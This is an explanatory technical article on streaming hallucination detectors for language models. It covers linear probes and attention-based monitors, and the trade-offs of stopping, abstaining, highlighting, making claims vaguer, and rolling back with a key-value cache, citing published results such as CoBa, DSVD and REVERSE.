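# Halting, regenerating or editing text when a streaming hallucination detector fires

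## What a streaming hallucination detector does and what can follow an alarm

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its output usually reads well but is sometimes false, such as a court case that never happened, a wrong birth year, or a citation of a nonexistent article. Researchers call such output hallucination. A streaming hallucination detector is a program that scores how likely the model's words are to be false while the model is still producing them. When a score crosses a preset level, called the trigger threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The system that runs the model can then end the answer, warn the reader, delete the suspect words (the flagged span) and have the model try again, or look the matter up.

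The older method is to check text after it is finished. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, describe how checkers such as FActScore and SAFE split a text into single claims, search for evidence on each and judge the claim by what the search returns. One sentence can yield tens of claims, and each claim can require several searches. This is acceptable for grading a model in a laboratory but far too slow when a reader is watching the text appear.

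### How a model writes, and where a detector can step in

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. A decoding rule picks one token, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by probability. The token joins the text and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole text s₁ … sₙ, written in response to a prompt or document C, is therefore a product of single steps:

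p(s₁ … sₙ | C) = p(s₁ | C) × p(s₂ | C, s₁) × … × p(sₙ | C, s₁ … sₙ₋₁)

A wrong token becomes part of the context for every later prediction. Molnár and Tajti (2026), in *Local Backtracking Mechanisms in Generative Modelling*, call this an irreversibility problem, because ordinary generation only adds tokens and never removes the mistake. But the model generates each token only when the surrounding program calls it, so the program can inspect the newest token and delete it before requesting the next one.

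*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) illustrates the timing with "The capital of France is Zurich." The detector's score jumps near "Zurich" and passes a threshold of 0.70 within about 1.2 tokens of the start of the error. An alarm at that point saves an average of 18.4 steps on false completions.

An error can begin before the word that triggers the alarm. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, in which a model summarizes a text about someone who lives with a dog. The model writes "I live in", which is fluent and not yet false, but the text names no place, so any continuation would be invented. The detector flags "New York", but the fix is to go back one more token and replace "in" with "with", which allows "I live with my dog." A system that deleted only the flagged word could only replace it with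 another invented place.

If the interface shows each token as soon as it is generated, the reader has already seen "Zurich" by the time the system deletes it. A system that deletes text therefore has to either hold back a few tokens from the screen or remove words the reader has already seen.

### The key-value cache

Deleting text takes little computation because the model does not have to process the whole remaining passage again. Most systems already keep the intermediate results in a key-value cache for speed.

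In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer turns each token into several lists of numbers, among them a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer computes a query q for it, compares q with the keys K of all tokens up to that point, and uses the results as weights for averaging the values V:

attention(q, K, V) = softmax(q·K / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. Sebastian Raschka's *KV cache* gives a small example. The model processes the prompt "Time flies" and stores a key and a value for each word at every layer. The decoding rule picks "fast". On the next call, the model processes only "fast", computes its key and value, and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.

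The cache is useful for corrections because a token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. As Hugging Face's *Caching* explains, a token's stored representation therefore never changes once the model has processed it. The cache for "Time flies fast" is the cache for "Time flies" with one more entry per layer, so the system can undo "fast" by dropping that entry from each layer. Deleting the latest tokens and resuming generation from an earlier point is called rollback.

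Molnár and Tajti built it this way for code generation, cropping the text and the cache to the same position. They also rewind the internal state of the component that decides when to go back, because that state also depends on the deleted tokens. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, put the extra computation for a one-token rollback at one run of the model, about 0.01 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters. They worked on mathematics problems, not factual text. The computation already spent on the deleted tokens is also lost, and a longer rollback loses more of it.

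Restoring the cache does not correct the error by itself. If the decoding rule always picks the most likely token, the same cache will produce the same token again, so something else has to change on the second attempt. Liu and colleagues keep a list of rejected tokens for each point in the text, and Gupta and Kumar slightly shift the model's internal state.

### One detector in detail

Obeso and colleagues chose to look for false entities (names, dates, places, quantities and citations). An entity has a clear first and last token, whereas a claim often can't be checked until the sentence is complete.

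Their detector learns from examples of true and false entities. To build these, the researchers started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that call for long factual answers, and made a set ten times larger with questions on specialist topics, biographies, requests for references and landmark court cases. They added a request for as many specific details as possible to each question, which encourages a model to invent things. The model under study wrote the answers. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities, searched for each and labelled it as supported, not supported or insufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. They discarded any label whose text did not appear word for word in the answer, because the labelling model occasionally "corrected" statements that the answer did not contain.

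The labels are only moderately accurate. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. In a test with errors planted in rephrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 729 of 904 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. Mistakes in the labels can make a detector look worse than it is when it is evaluated against them, and a detector trained on the labels can learn those mistakes.

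The detector itself, a linear probe, is very small. While the model processes token i, each layer produces a list of numbers, the hidden state h_i. The probe takes the hidden state from a layer about 95% of the way through the model (the 30th of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama) and computes

p_i = sigmoid(w·h_i + b)

The vector w holds one weight per number in the hidden state, b is a single constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds w and b. The model already computes h_i to choose token i + 1, so the detector can score token i after the model writes it and before the model writes the next one. The score requires little extra computation beyond the dot product of w and h_i.

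The training objective takes some care, because a label covers a whole entity while the error may sit in a corner of it. In "born in 2002" perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues combine two penalties:

loss = (1 − ω) × (penalty on every token) + ω × (penalty on the highest-scoring token of each entity)

Early in training, ω is 0 and the probe learns from every token, with tokens inside entities counting ten times as much as the rest. As ω rises to 1, training shifts toward requiring the probe to give a high score to at least one token in each false entity and low scores to all tokens in each true entity.

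When the probe is in use, an entity's score is likewise the highest score among its tokens. An average could hide a strong signal on one token if the tokens around it had weak ones, and the signal does seem to be uneven. Liu and colleagues measured token probabilities in annotated summaries and found an average of 0.2 at the token where a hallucination begins, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for sound tokens. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) tests the effect of position by comparing tokens at each place in a false span with tokens from sound text. Taking the highest score works whether the strongest signal is on the first token, as in those summaries, or the last, as in "2002". In a live system, it also means that the alarm can fire in the middle of an entity. The median entity in the probe's data is 5 tokens long, and a tenth have 13 or more.

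Obeso and colleagues also built a version that adjusts the model's earlier layers with small trainable add-ons (LoRA adapters). This improves detection but can change what the model writes, so they penalize drift from the original model's probabilities. On long answers, this version finds about 70% of false entities while flagging 10% of true ones.

Two gaps affect any system built on the probe. First, many errors combine real things incorrectly, such as saying that a real scientist was elected to a real academy in the wrong year, so there is no invented entity to find. The probe detects some of these errors because the labelling model sometimes marked the whole phrase. Second, the published rates count only labelled entities. A system that reacts to any high-scoring token can also react to an ordinary word between entities, and an entity-level false alarm rate leaves those alarms out.

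### Other signals, and two meanings of "false"

The alternative that requires the least computation is to use the model's own token probability. Liu and colleagues flag a token when its probability falls below a limit, 0.2 for one of their models. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, can be used in the same way. Semantic entropy requires the model to generate several continuations from the same point (ten in the comparison by Obeso and colleagues) and measures how much their meanings differ. Other detectors track changes in the hidden states, between layers in Badu's case and between successive tokens in Gupta and Kumar's. A second model can check the text as it is generated. Detectors can also compare the text with a source document. *LettuceDetect* (2025) uses a small model to label each token of an answer based on the question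 and the supplied documents. One of the detectors in Leon Beccard's *LettucePrevent* (2026), which grew out of a master's thesis, rejects any number that does not occur in the source.

A source check and the entity probe measure different things. The probe targets claims that are false about the world. For summaries, Liu and colleagues define a hallucination as a span that the document does not support, whether or not it is true. Suppose a document gives revenue of 2,400 million for 2021 and 3,100 million for 2022. A summary that reports 29% growth is correct, but the number check would reject it because "29" does not appear in the source. If the document's 2022 figure is wrong, a summary that copies it passes the check but is false. Badu warns against treating these categories as interchangeable. The warning also applies to repairs, because a summarizing system already has its evidence,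 while a system answering from memory must find it.

### What can follow an alarm

| Response | When it acts | What happens to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or abstain | At the alarm | Generation ends; the system declines to give the answer or the claim |
| Mark doubt | At the alarm, or once the span is complete | The words stay, with a highlight or a hedge |
| Roll back | At the alarm | The system deletes the latest tokens and the model takes another path |
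| Resample | After a token or a short chunk | The model writes several candidates and a scorer picks one |
| Block | Before the model writes the word | The system lowers the probability of suspect candidates |
| Check and rewrite | At the end of a sentence | The same model revises the claim (self-correction), or a search supplies evidence for a new version (evidence-backed correction) |

These categories overlap in practice. *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) combines resampling with rollback, replacing suspect tokens in a partial answer by sampling several candidates for each and keeping only the best-scoring paths. Blocking follows an "alarm" only in a loose sense, since the detector scores words that the model has proposed but not yet added to the text.

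### The measures, and an example to carry forward

Factual precision is the share of a text's claims that are true or, when the text is checked against a document, supported by that document. Completeness is how much of the true and relevant content the text contains. Factual precision has to be measured alongside completeness because a system can reach perfect precision by writing only one true sentence.

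Recall is the share of false items that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of true items that do. Both depend on how the items are counted. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) computes recall over tokens, so a false citation of fifteen tokens counts fifteen times as much as a false one-token name, while Obeso and colleagues count each once. Delay also matters when the system acts in mid-sentence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) examines how short the lag between the start of a false span and the alarm can be at a fixed false alarm rate.

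Now take an answer with 40 entities, of which 32 are true and 8 are false. Its factual precision, counted by entity, is 80%. Give it a detector with 70% recall at a 10% false alarm rate, close to the stronger probe's results on long answers. (The 32 and the 8 are assumptions, picked for easy arithmetic.) Over many such answers, the average counts are these:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
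| False entities | 5.6 | 2.4 | 8 |
| True entities | 3.2 | 28.8 | 32 |
| All entities | 8.8 | 31.2 | 40 |

The counts apply when the model writes the whole answer and the detector only records alarms. Once the system acts on an alarm, the later text can change, and so can the number of correct or incorrect entities in it.

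## The case for stopping, abstaining or marking doubt

A detector's score is a single number, which can indicate that "2002" is probably wrong but cannot supply a better year. Stopping at least lets a system avoid asserting an error it cannot repair. It requires no second model to compare alternatives and no search engine to find evidence. Because it adds no facts, it cannot replace one falsehood with another. The surrounding program stops requesting tokens and, if the question calls for a reply, prints "I don't know."

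Detectors are also getting easier to reuse. A probe reads the hidden states of one particular model, so each new model normally needs its own probe. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that instead reads attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Similar attention patterns appear in different models, but in different places. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, yet each head's response to the same hallucinated token is almost uncorrelated between the two models (r = 0.04). The monitor therefore ignores the order of the heads within a layer, and it works on models that were not in its training data. It scores text during generation with less than 8% overhead, and a system can use the score to halt a response partway through.

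### Abstaining on short questions

Obeso and colleagues tested stopping on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions for which a grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. As soon as the probe's score for any token passed a threshold t, they halted the model and returned an abstention such as "I don't know." They measured the attempt rate (the share of questions the system answered) and the conditional accuracy (the share of those answers that were correct).

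At t = 1.0, which effectively turns monitoring off, Llama-3.3-70B attempted just under 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. As t fell, the model attempted fewer questions and got a larger share of them right. The table compares no monitoring with t = 0.5 for all five models. The last two columns are calculated by multiplying the other figures.

| Model | Attempt rate | Conditional accuracy | Correct answers per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
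|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 |

Stopping removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, but also 46% to 71% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues say that a meaningful reduction in errors requires giving up about half of the correct answers, which they call impractical where users expect both accuracy and help.

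Whether monitoring is worth the correct answers it loses depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. Per 1,000 questions, Llama-3.3-70B scores 212 − 549c without monitoring and 96 − 95c with it. Monitoring gives the higher score once c exceeds about 0.26, which means a wrong answer does about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. A wrong drug dose or an invented court case surely does more harm than that. But half of the answers the monitored system still gives are wrong, so once c passes about 1 it scores below zero, and refusing every question would be better. A stricter threshold would raise that upper limit, but the system would abstain even more often.

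The probe also halted 55% of the 70B model's correct answers. This figure is not directly comparable to the 10% false alarm rate quoted for long text, because the threshold there was set to produce a 10% rate, and that rate leaves out alarms outside labelled entities.

### Stopping partway through a long answer

Stopping a long answer at the first alarm loses the rest of the answer, most of which may have been true, whereas abstaining on a short question loses only one answer.

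In the example of 40 entities, 8.8 raise an alarm on average, a chance of 0.22 per entity. Assume that the alarms are independent and that the true and false entities come in random order. The chance that the first k entities all pass is then 0.78ᵏ, and the expected number of entities before the first alarm is

0.78 + 0.78² + … + 0.78⁴⁰ ≈ 0.78 / 0.22 ≈ 3.5

About 92% of the entities that truncation keeps are true. Deleting only the flagged entities would leave about 31, also 92% true. The precision is the same because both policies keep only entities that raise no alarm. Truncation discards about 28 more entities that the detector would have passed, about 25 of them true. Fewer than one truncated answer in 20,000 would reach its end. False alarms alone would stop even an answer with 40 true entities and no errors after about 9 entities on average.

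The assumption that errors fall in random order is doubtful. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) had models write biographies and then labelled each fact as true or false. For every possible split point, they averaged the share of true facts before it with the share of false facts after it, and they used the highest average as the text's score. A text with all its true facts first scores 1, and one with no clear pattern scores around 0.5. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 both averaged 0.78. The beginning of a text was more reliable than the rest, which favors cutting off the end.

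In the most favorable case, all 32 true entities in the example come before the 8 false ones. Truncation then leaves about 8.7 entities, nearly all of them true, but false alarms still end the answer after about a quarter of its true content.

Spataru and colleagues measured the cost on the Llama 2 biographies, using several stopping rules:

| Where the text stops | Facts per text | Precision | True facts kept |
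|---|---|---|---|
| At full length | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% |
| When an end-of-text token is among the 5 likeliest | 14.5 | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| When an end-of-text token is among the 10 likeliest | 5.4 | 70.3% | 18.9% |
| When sentences differ too much from fresh samples (middle setting) | 13.4 | 67.6% | 46.3% |
| At the best split, found from the labels | 10.0 | 81.7% | 41.8% |

The last rule cannot be used in practice because it requires knowing which facts are false. Even with that knowledge, it loses more than half of the true facts, because the shift toward false facts often comes early. In 37% of the biographies, the best split fell within the first tenth of the facts, and fewer than 7% had ten true facts before the first false one. These models are several years old and made far more errors than current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many true facts truncation would lose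 today.

Truncation makes more sense when later text depends on earlier text. If the third line of a calculation is wrong, the lines below it are usually useless, even if each follows correctly from the one above. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) trains a model to act on this distinction, so that it needs no detector afterwards. The researchers had a model write answers, split them into single facts or steps, and asked a larger model to check these against reference material. In biographies, where the facts don't depend on each other, they deleted the false ones. In mathematics, medical answers and code, they replaced everything from the first error onward with "Unsure from here". They then trained the original model on the edited answers.

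One Llama-3-70B model, trained this way on all four subjects and tuned for accuracy, raised the share of correct facts and steps from 51% to 87%. Its average completeness was 25%, roughly half of what ordinary training achieved. To test whether shorter answers alone explained such gains, the researchers trimmed ordinary answers from the end to the same average length. They compared the two methods on a score that combines accuracy and completeness, using models trained for one subject each. On biographies, where the model was usually wrong, selective training scored 0.33 and trimming scored 0.12. On medical answers, where the model was usually right, selective training had no advantage, scoring 0.81 to trimming's 0.82.

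### Dropping a claim or making it vaguer

For text made of separate facts, the obvious improvement is to remove only the doubtful claim. Making the claim less specific may even preserve part of it. If the evidence shows that two parties signed an agreement in Geneva but not when, the system can drop the year and keep the city.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, compared these options on GPT-5.4's answers to all the LongFact questions. Their system splits a finished answer into claims and writes one vaguer version of each. A scorer then rates how well the available evidence supports each version. The system keeps the original claim if it passes its threshold, uses the vaguer version if only that passes a separate threshold, and omits the claim if neither passes. In the last column below, each supported claim earns 1 point in its original form or 0.6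 in its vaguer form, and the total is divided by the number of claims in the original answer.

| Policy | Claims kept | Precision | Supported detail kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Abstain from whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 61.8% |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Make vaguer, or delete | 11,085 | 98.7% | 92.6% |

Abstaining from whole answers loses about a third of the supported detail and is no more precise than deleting single claims. Making claims vaguer instead of deleting them makes a much smaller difference, keeping 262 more claims, or about 2% of the draft.

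Deletion works so well here because the scorer is accurate. The figures imply that deletion removed about 85% of the unsupported claims and only about 1% of the supported ones. The corresponding rates for the probe in the 40-entity example are 70% and 10%. The scorer had access to the evidence, and Huang and colleagues fitted it on the same kind of labels they used for grading, though on different questions.

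Making claims vaguer helps more when the system has only the model's own confidence to rely on. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, asked five models to rate their confidence in each claim of a finished answer. For each doubtful claim, the model wrote a series of increasingly vague versions, ending with an empty one, and rated those too. The system chose the most specific version above a confidence threshold, and the model then rewrote the chosen claims as continuous text. Goren and colleagues plotted the error rate against the amount of information retained at every threshold. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, making them vaguer reduced the area under that curve by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact questions.

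A vaguer claim can keep much of the original's information. Goren and colleagues measure information by how few people in the database Wikidata fit a description. By that measure, "born in England" keeps about 70% of the information in "born in London." They acknowledge that a reader may still need the removed detail, but in their comparisons, human and model judges generally preferred the edited answers to the originals.

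When confidence scores are poor, omitting doubtful claims removes much of the output. In one test in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, rated its own claims. The paper's method held the error rate below the 30% target but retained only 31.8% of the claims.

All of this is harder to do while text is streaming. Huang and colleagues and Goren and colleagues both edit a finished draft, but an alarm on the year arrives while the model is in the middle of the sentence. The system can hold the sentence back until it is complete and then edit it, or it can delete the unfinished claim and have the model continue, though the model may make the same claim again. Telling the model in advance to be only as specific as its confidence allows fits streaming best. But when Goren and colleagues tested that instruction, it had a higher error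 rate than their editing method at the same level of retained information, by an average of 12 percentage points on biographies and 10 on LongFact questions.

Training may work better than an instruction. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to divide its reasoning into separate claims and state its confidence in each, so that a system can leave low-confidence claims out of the answer.

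### Leaving the words and marking them

The system can mark words that the reader has already seen, so it does not have to hold text back. Marking also deletes nothing, so in the 40-entity example all 40 entities stay on the page, with 8.8 highlighted on average. About 64% of the highlighted entities are false, compared with 8% of the rest.

A system can also mark doubt in words. Ever, which checks and rewrites each sentence, uses a "not sure" flag for claims it cannot repair. Obeso and colleagues accidentally got some models to express doubt when they trained the adapter version of their probe with little restraint on changes to the model's output. One model gave the wrong name for a referee and immediately added that it could not confirm this. Another cited studies on collagen, then stated in its reference list that it could not find them. The researchers present both examples as anecdotes.

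*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* also describes a variant that labels doubtful steps as uncertain instead of cutting them, as the main version does. Its answers were about as complete as those from ordinary training, and its unlabelled steps were about as accurate as the main version's. The researchers left biographies out of this test because a model could add any number of statements labelled "uncertain." This is a real weakness of marking, since allowing a model to label its guesses reduces the incentive to omit them.

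Marks help only if readers use them well, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) gave 148 employees of their company AI-written biographies in which 43% of the facts were false on average. Each participant saw one of five versions. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could check the linked Wikipedia article.

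| Version | Correct judgments | Trust in the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78% | 3.22 |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| False parts deleted, with "[..]" in their place | 86% | 3.87 |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

Readers did significantly better when erroneous text was deleted or made vague than when it was highlighted. The gap between highlighted errors and plain text was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that highlighting is worse than leaving errors unmarked. Participants opened the Wikipedia article in 37% of tasks with highlighted errors and 58% with plain text, a difference that was also not significant. Some may have taken the highlights as a substitute for checking.

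The study also tested deletion and vagueness under ideal conditions. Human fact-checkers supplied the labels, so the "detector" was close to perfect, and the researchers corrected the vague versions by hand. Readers trusted those texts more, justifiably, because the false statements were gone. With the detector from the 40-entity example, deletion would leave 2.4 false entities among about 31, and readers would trust those more too, without any warning.

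Highlighting has a similar problem, because readers may assume that someone has checked the unmarked text, as *SpanUQ* (2026) points out. The danger is greatest with detectors that look for disagreement between repeated samples, since a false claim that the model repeats in every sample gets a low uncertainty score. One remedy is to color every phrase on a scale, so that no text is left unmarked. Participants in *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) preferred this style and found accuracy easier to check than with plain text. Showing the scores also raised their trust, which is beneficial only if the scores are reliable.

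Easier checking does not guarantee better decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. Users could not tell which answers with the same score were correct. The evidence for verbal hedges is somewhat better. Do and Geyer describe a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" reduced overreliance and improved readers' judgments.

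Readers may also need help deciding what to check. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people read long AI-written texts and mark whatever seemed uncertain. Many doubts were about how two pieces of information related, such as a person's ancestry and the city where he grew up, which highlighting a single name cannot show. Their system groups doubtful material into items, ranks them, explains each concern and suggests what to do about it. In a test, 18 participants who could do only a limited amount of checking verified text more efficiently with this system than with plain confidence cues, and they reported a lower workload. But a full ranking requires the whole answer, so a live system could show only provisional marks until the model had finished writing.

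## The case for going back and choosing different words

Stopping, deleting and hedging all leave the reader with less than a full answer. Rollback aims to keep the answer whole by having the model replace the flagged words. It needs no search engine or second model, because the true word may already be among the possible next tokens, ranked just below a false one. *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model ranks "Finland" above the correct candidate, "Estonia".

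A detector can also judge doubtful words better after the model has written them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DSVD*, trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be correct. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one (0.5 is guessing). On science questions, a classifier given only the state after the question scored 0.65, while one given the state after the answer scored 0.87. On two other question sets the gain was smaller, from 0.63 to 0.77 and from 0.68 to 0.76. A system that waits for this better information then has to delete some of the words.

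### Correction with Backtracking

An early form of the method is Correction with Backtracking (CoBa), which Liu and colleagues built for summaries in 2023. They acknowledge that King and colleagues had described a very similar method in 2022, in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*. CoBa can apply two tests to each token the model proposes, and failing either one raises an alarm:

- **Probability.** The model gives the token a probability below a limit δ.
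- **Distance.** The token is unlike every word in the source document. The system compares embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for a token's meaning, and raises an alarm if the smallest cosine distance to any document token exceeds a limit φ.

For the older of their two models, Flan-T5, δ is 0.2 and φ is 0.5. The search then runs as follows:

1. The model proposes a next token. If the token passes, it joins the summary.
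2. If the token fails, the system adds it to a list of rejected tokens for that exact beginning and looks for another.
3. If no token passes, the system deletes the last token it had accepted, adds that one to the list for the shorter beginning, and tries again from there.
4. If it has gone all the way back to the start, it accepts a token anyway and moves forward.
5. It counts every step in either direction. After 10T steps, where T is the maximum length of a summary, it turns backtracking off and writes the summary with greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token.

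Computer scientists call this depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes and backs up only as far as necessary. The third step turns "I live in" into "I live with my dog."

The probability test keeps the search narrow. Probabilities add up to one, so no more than five tokens can reach 0.2, and usually far fewer do. If the most likely token falls below 0.2, all the others do too, and the system has to go back at least one step. A search can still take many steps. T was 200 in the experiments, which allows 2,000 steps, and Liu and colleagues report that fewer than 3% of summaries hit that limit at moderate thresholds. The drawback of the fall-back is that it delivers unchecked text for exactly those documents on which the search failed.

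Liu and colleagues measured the results with AlignScore, a trained model that rates from 0 to 1 how well a document supports a summary. The table shows results for three collections of news articles.

| Model and collection | Greedy decoding | Backtracking, probability test | Backtracking, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Newsroom | 0.765 | 0.821 | 0.865 |
| Flan-T5, XSUM | 0.723 | 0.752 | 0.791 |
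| Flan-T5, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.840 | 0.869 | 0.884 |
| LLaMA, Newsroom | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.729 |
| LLaMA, XSUM | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.805 |
| LLaMA, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.750 | 0.753 | 0.759 |

The Flan-T5 gains are substantial, and the summaries did not get shorter. A slower rival method, which drafts the rest of the summary for each of the five most likely tokens before picking one, scored 0.816 on Newsroom. The LLaMA gains are much smaller. Liu and colleagues attribute this to LLaMA's summaries being more faithful to begin with, but LLaMA started with the lower score on two of the three collections. Its summaries are also much longer, which makes the two models hard to compare.

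In one of their examples, a summary credited the film "Looper" to John Sutter, a name that does not occur in the article, and backtracking replaced it with the correct name, Rian Johnson. In another, the distance test removed "United" from "Scunthorpe United" because the article calls the football club only "Scunthorpe". The club's name is Scunthorpe United, so the edit made the summary more faithful to its source but no more accurate.

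### Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding

CoBa deletes one token at a time, which suits a detector that reacts at the first wrong word. Guo and colleagues found that their detector reacted slightly late on average. A detector can tell little from a phrase such as "located in New" until the next word arrives. Their system, Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding (DSVD), therefore goes back a fixed distance.

The way they label training data is close to the argument for rollback itself. They had each model answer questions with known answers. For every wrong response x₀ x₁ … they asked how likely the model would have been to give the correct answer g₀ g₁ … if it had switched to it at position i:

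score(i) = Σⱼ log p(gⱼ | x₀ … xᵢ₋₁, g₀ … gⱼ₋₁)

The position with the highest score is labeled the point of error, so the detector learns to recognize where the model came closest to producing the right answer. Some position gets this label even if the model had almost no chance of producing the right answer anywhere.

The detector has one small neural network for each layer of the model. Each network reads that layer's hidden state, and the detector averages their outputs to get a probability of error. The detector runs while the model computes the next token, and it adds about 5% extra time when no alarm occurs. An alarm goes off when any of the latest 10 tokens has a probability of error above 0.5.

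Guo and colleagues illustrate a rollback with the question "Which country is Fullers Bridge located in?"

1. The model writes that Fullers Bridge is located in New Zealand. The detector scores each token along the way, and one of them crosses 0.5.
2. The system goes back 10 tokens, which in such a short answer removes the whole claim about the location.
3. The model drafts several continuations. Three of them place the bridge in Australia, in England and, again, in New Zealand. (By default there are five drafts of 20 tokens, which the system finds by beam search, a procedure that extends several likely sequences side by side.)
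4. The system ranks the drafts by probability, with a penalty for tokens that the detector considers doubtful. Australia comes out on top.
5. The model carries on from there and places the bridge in Chatswood West, Sydney, which is correct.

A draft's rank depends on the sum, over its tokens, of

log p(token) − α log z(token)

where z is the detector's probability of error and α is 0.1. A low z makes the second term a bonus, so doubtful tokens lose out by comparison. Nothing bars the rejected words, and "New Zealand" could have won again. The penalty is also mild. If two drafts differ in one token, with z at 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, the difference is worth a factor of 9^0.1, or about 1.25, in probability. It can outweigh a strong preference of the model only if the doubt extends over many tokens.

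The table shows scores without and with the method, in percent. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and its score is the share of truthful answers. SciQ covers science, and EntityQuestions covers single facts about people, places and things. The last column shows the factual precision of biographies.

| Model | TruthfulQA | SciQ | EntityQuestions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
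| Llama-2-7B | 36.9 → 56.3 | 59.8 → 61.8 | 29.3 → 30.7 | 32.6 → 33.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.8 → 64.5 | 65.1 → 66.4 | 36.6 → 37.1 | 35.9 → 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.3 → 85.8 | 72.0 → 72.7 | 26.1 → 26.9 | 25.6 → 28.1 |

The improvements are small, apart from one very large gain on TruthfulQA for the oldest model. More than 60% of the facts in the biographies were still unsupported after correction.

Guo and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones matter. Without the penalty (α = 0), the biography scores fell only to 33.1, 37.1 and 26.9, which means much of the gain comes from going back and searching more widely, regardless of the ranking. The detector matters more, because when they replaced it with a simple rule that fires if the model's two most likely tokens are close in probability, two of the three models wrote less accurate biographies than with no rollback. *Token-Guard*,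 presented at a 2026 conference, also has a model check its own candidate fragments for risk.

### Two systems for image description

The next two systems describe pictures, and the errors are objects that are not in the picture. This is an easier setting than factual text because the model has the picture as evidence throughout. Measurement is also simple. Given a list of the objects in a picture, one can compute the share of mentioned objects that are absent (one minus the factual precision) and the share of listed objects that the caption mentions (its completeness, which the researchers call coverage).

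In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) present REVERSE, which trains a model to mark its own doubtful phrases. They added three markers to the vocabulary. One opens a phrase, one closes a phrase that the image supports, and one closes a phrase that it doesn't. They then took an existing collection of correct answers about images and planted errors in copies of them, using fixed rules or GPT-4o-mini. "A red plastic cup" might become "a green glass bottle". The resulting dataset has 6.8 million question-and-answer pairs, 2.9 million of them with errors. Each false answer stops right after the marker that closes an unsupported phrase. The words inside a false phrase don't count toward the training loss, so the model is trained to mark such phrases but not to write them.

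As the model writes, the system monitors the probability of the marker for doubt. That probability stays low even when a phrase is false, so the threshold is only 0.003 for the LLaVA models. When the probability passes the threshold, the system goes back to the end of the last phrase that the model marked as supported and tries again. If 10 attempts fail, the problem may have started earlier, so the system goes back to the end of the previous sentence. After 50 attempts in total, it stops and returns the text with a notice that it found an error it could not correct. The user sees none of the markers.

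Between attempts, the system raises the temperature in small steps, which gives less likely words a better chance, and adds a hint to the prompt that lists the suspect phrases. Wu and colleagues tested the parts separately on LLaVA-v1.5. The share of absent objects was 7.8% for the original model, 7.2% after the special training and 6.0% once resampling was on. The hint did not lower this share further but raised coverage from 51.0% to 52.2%.

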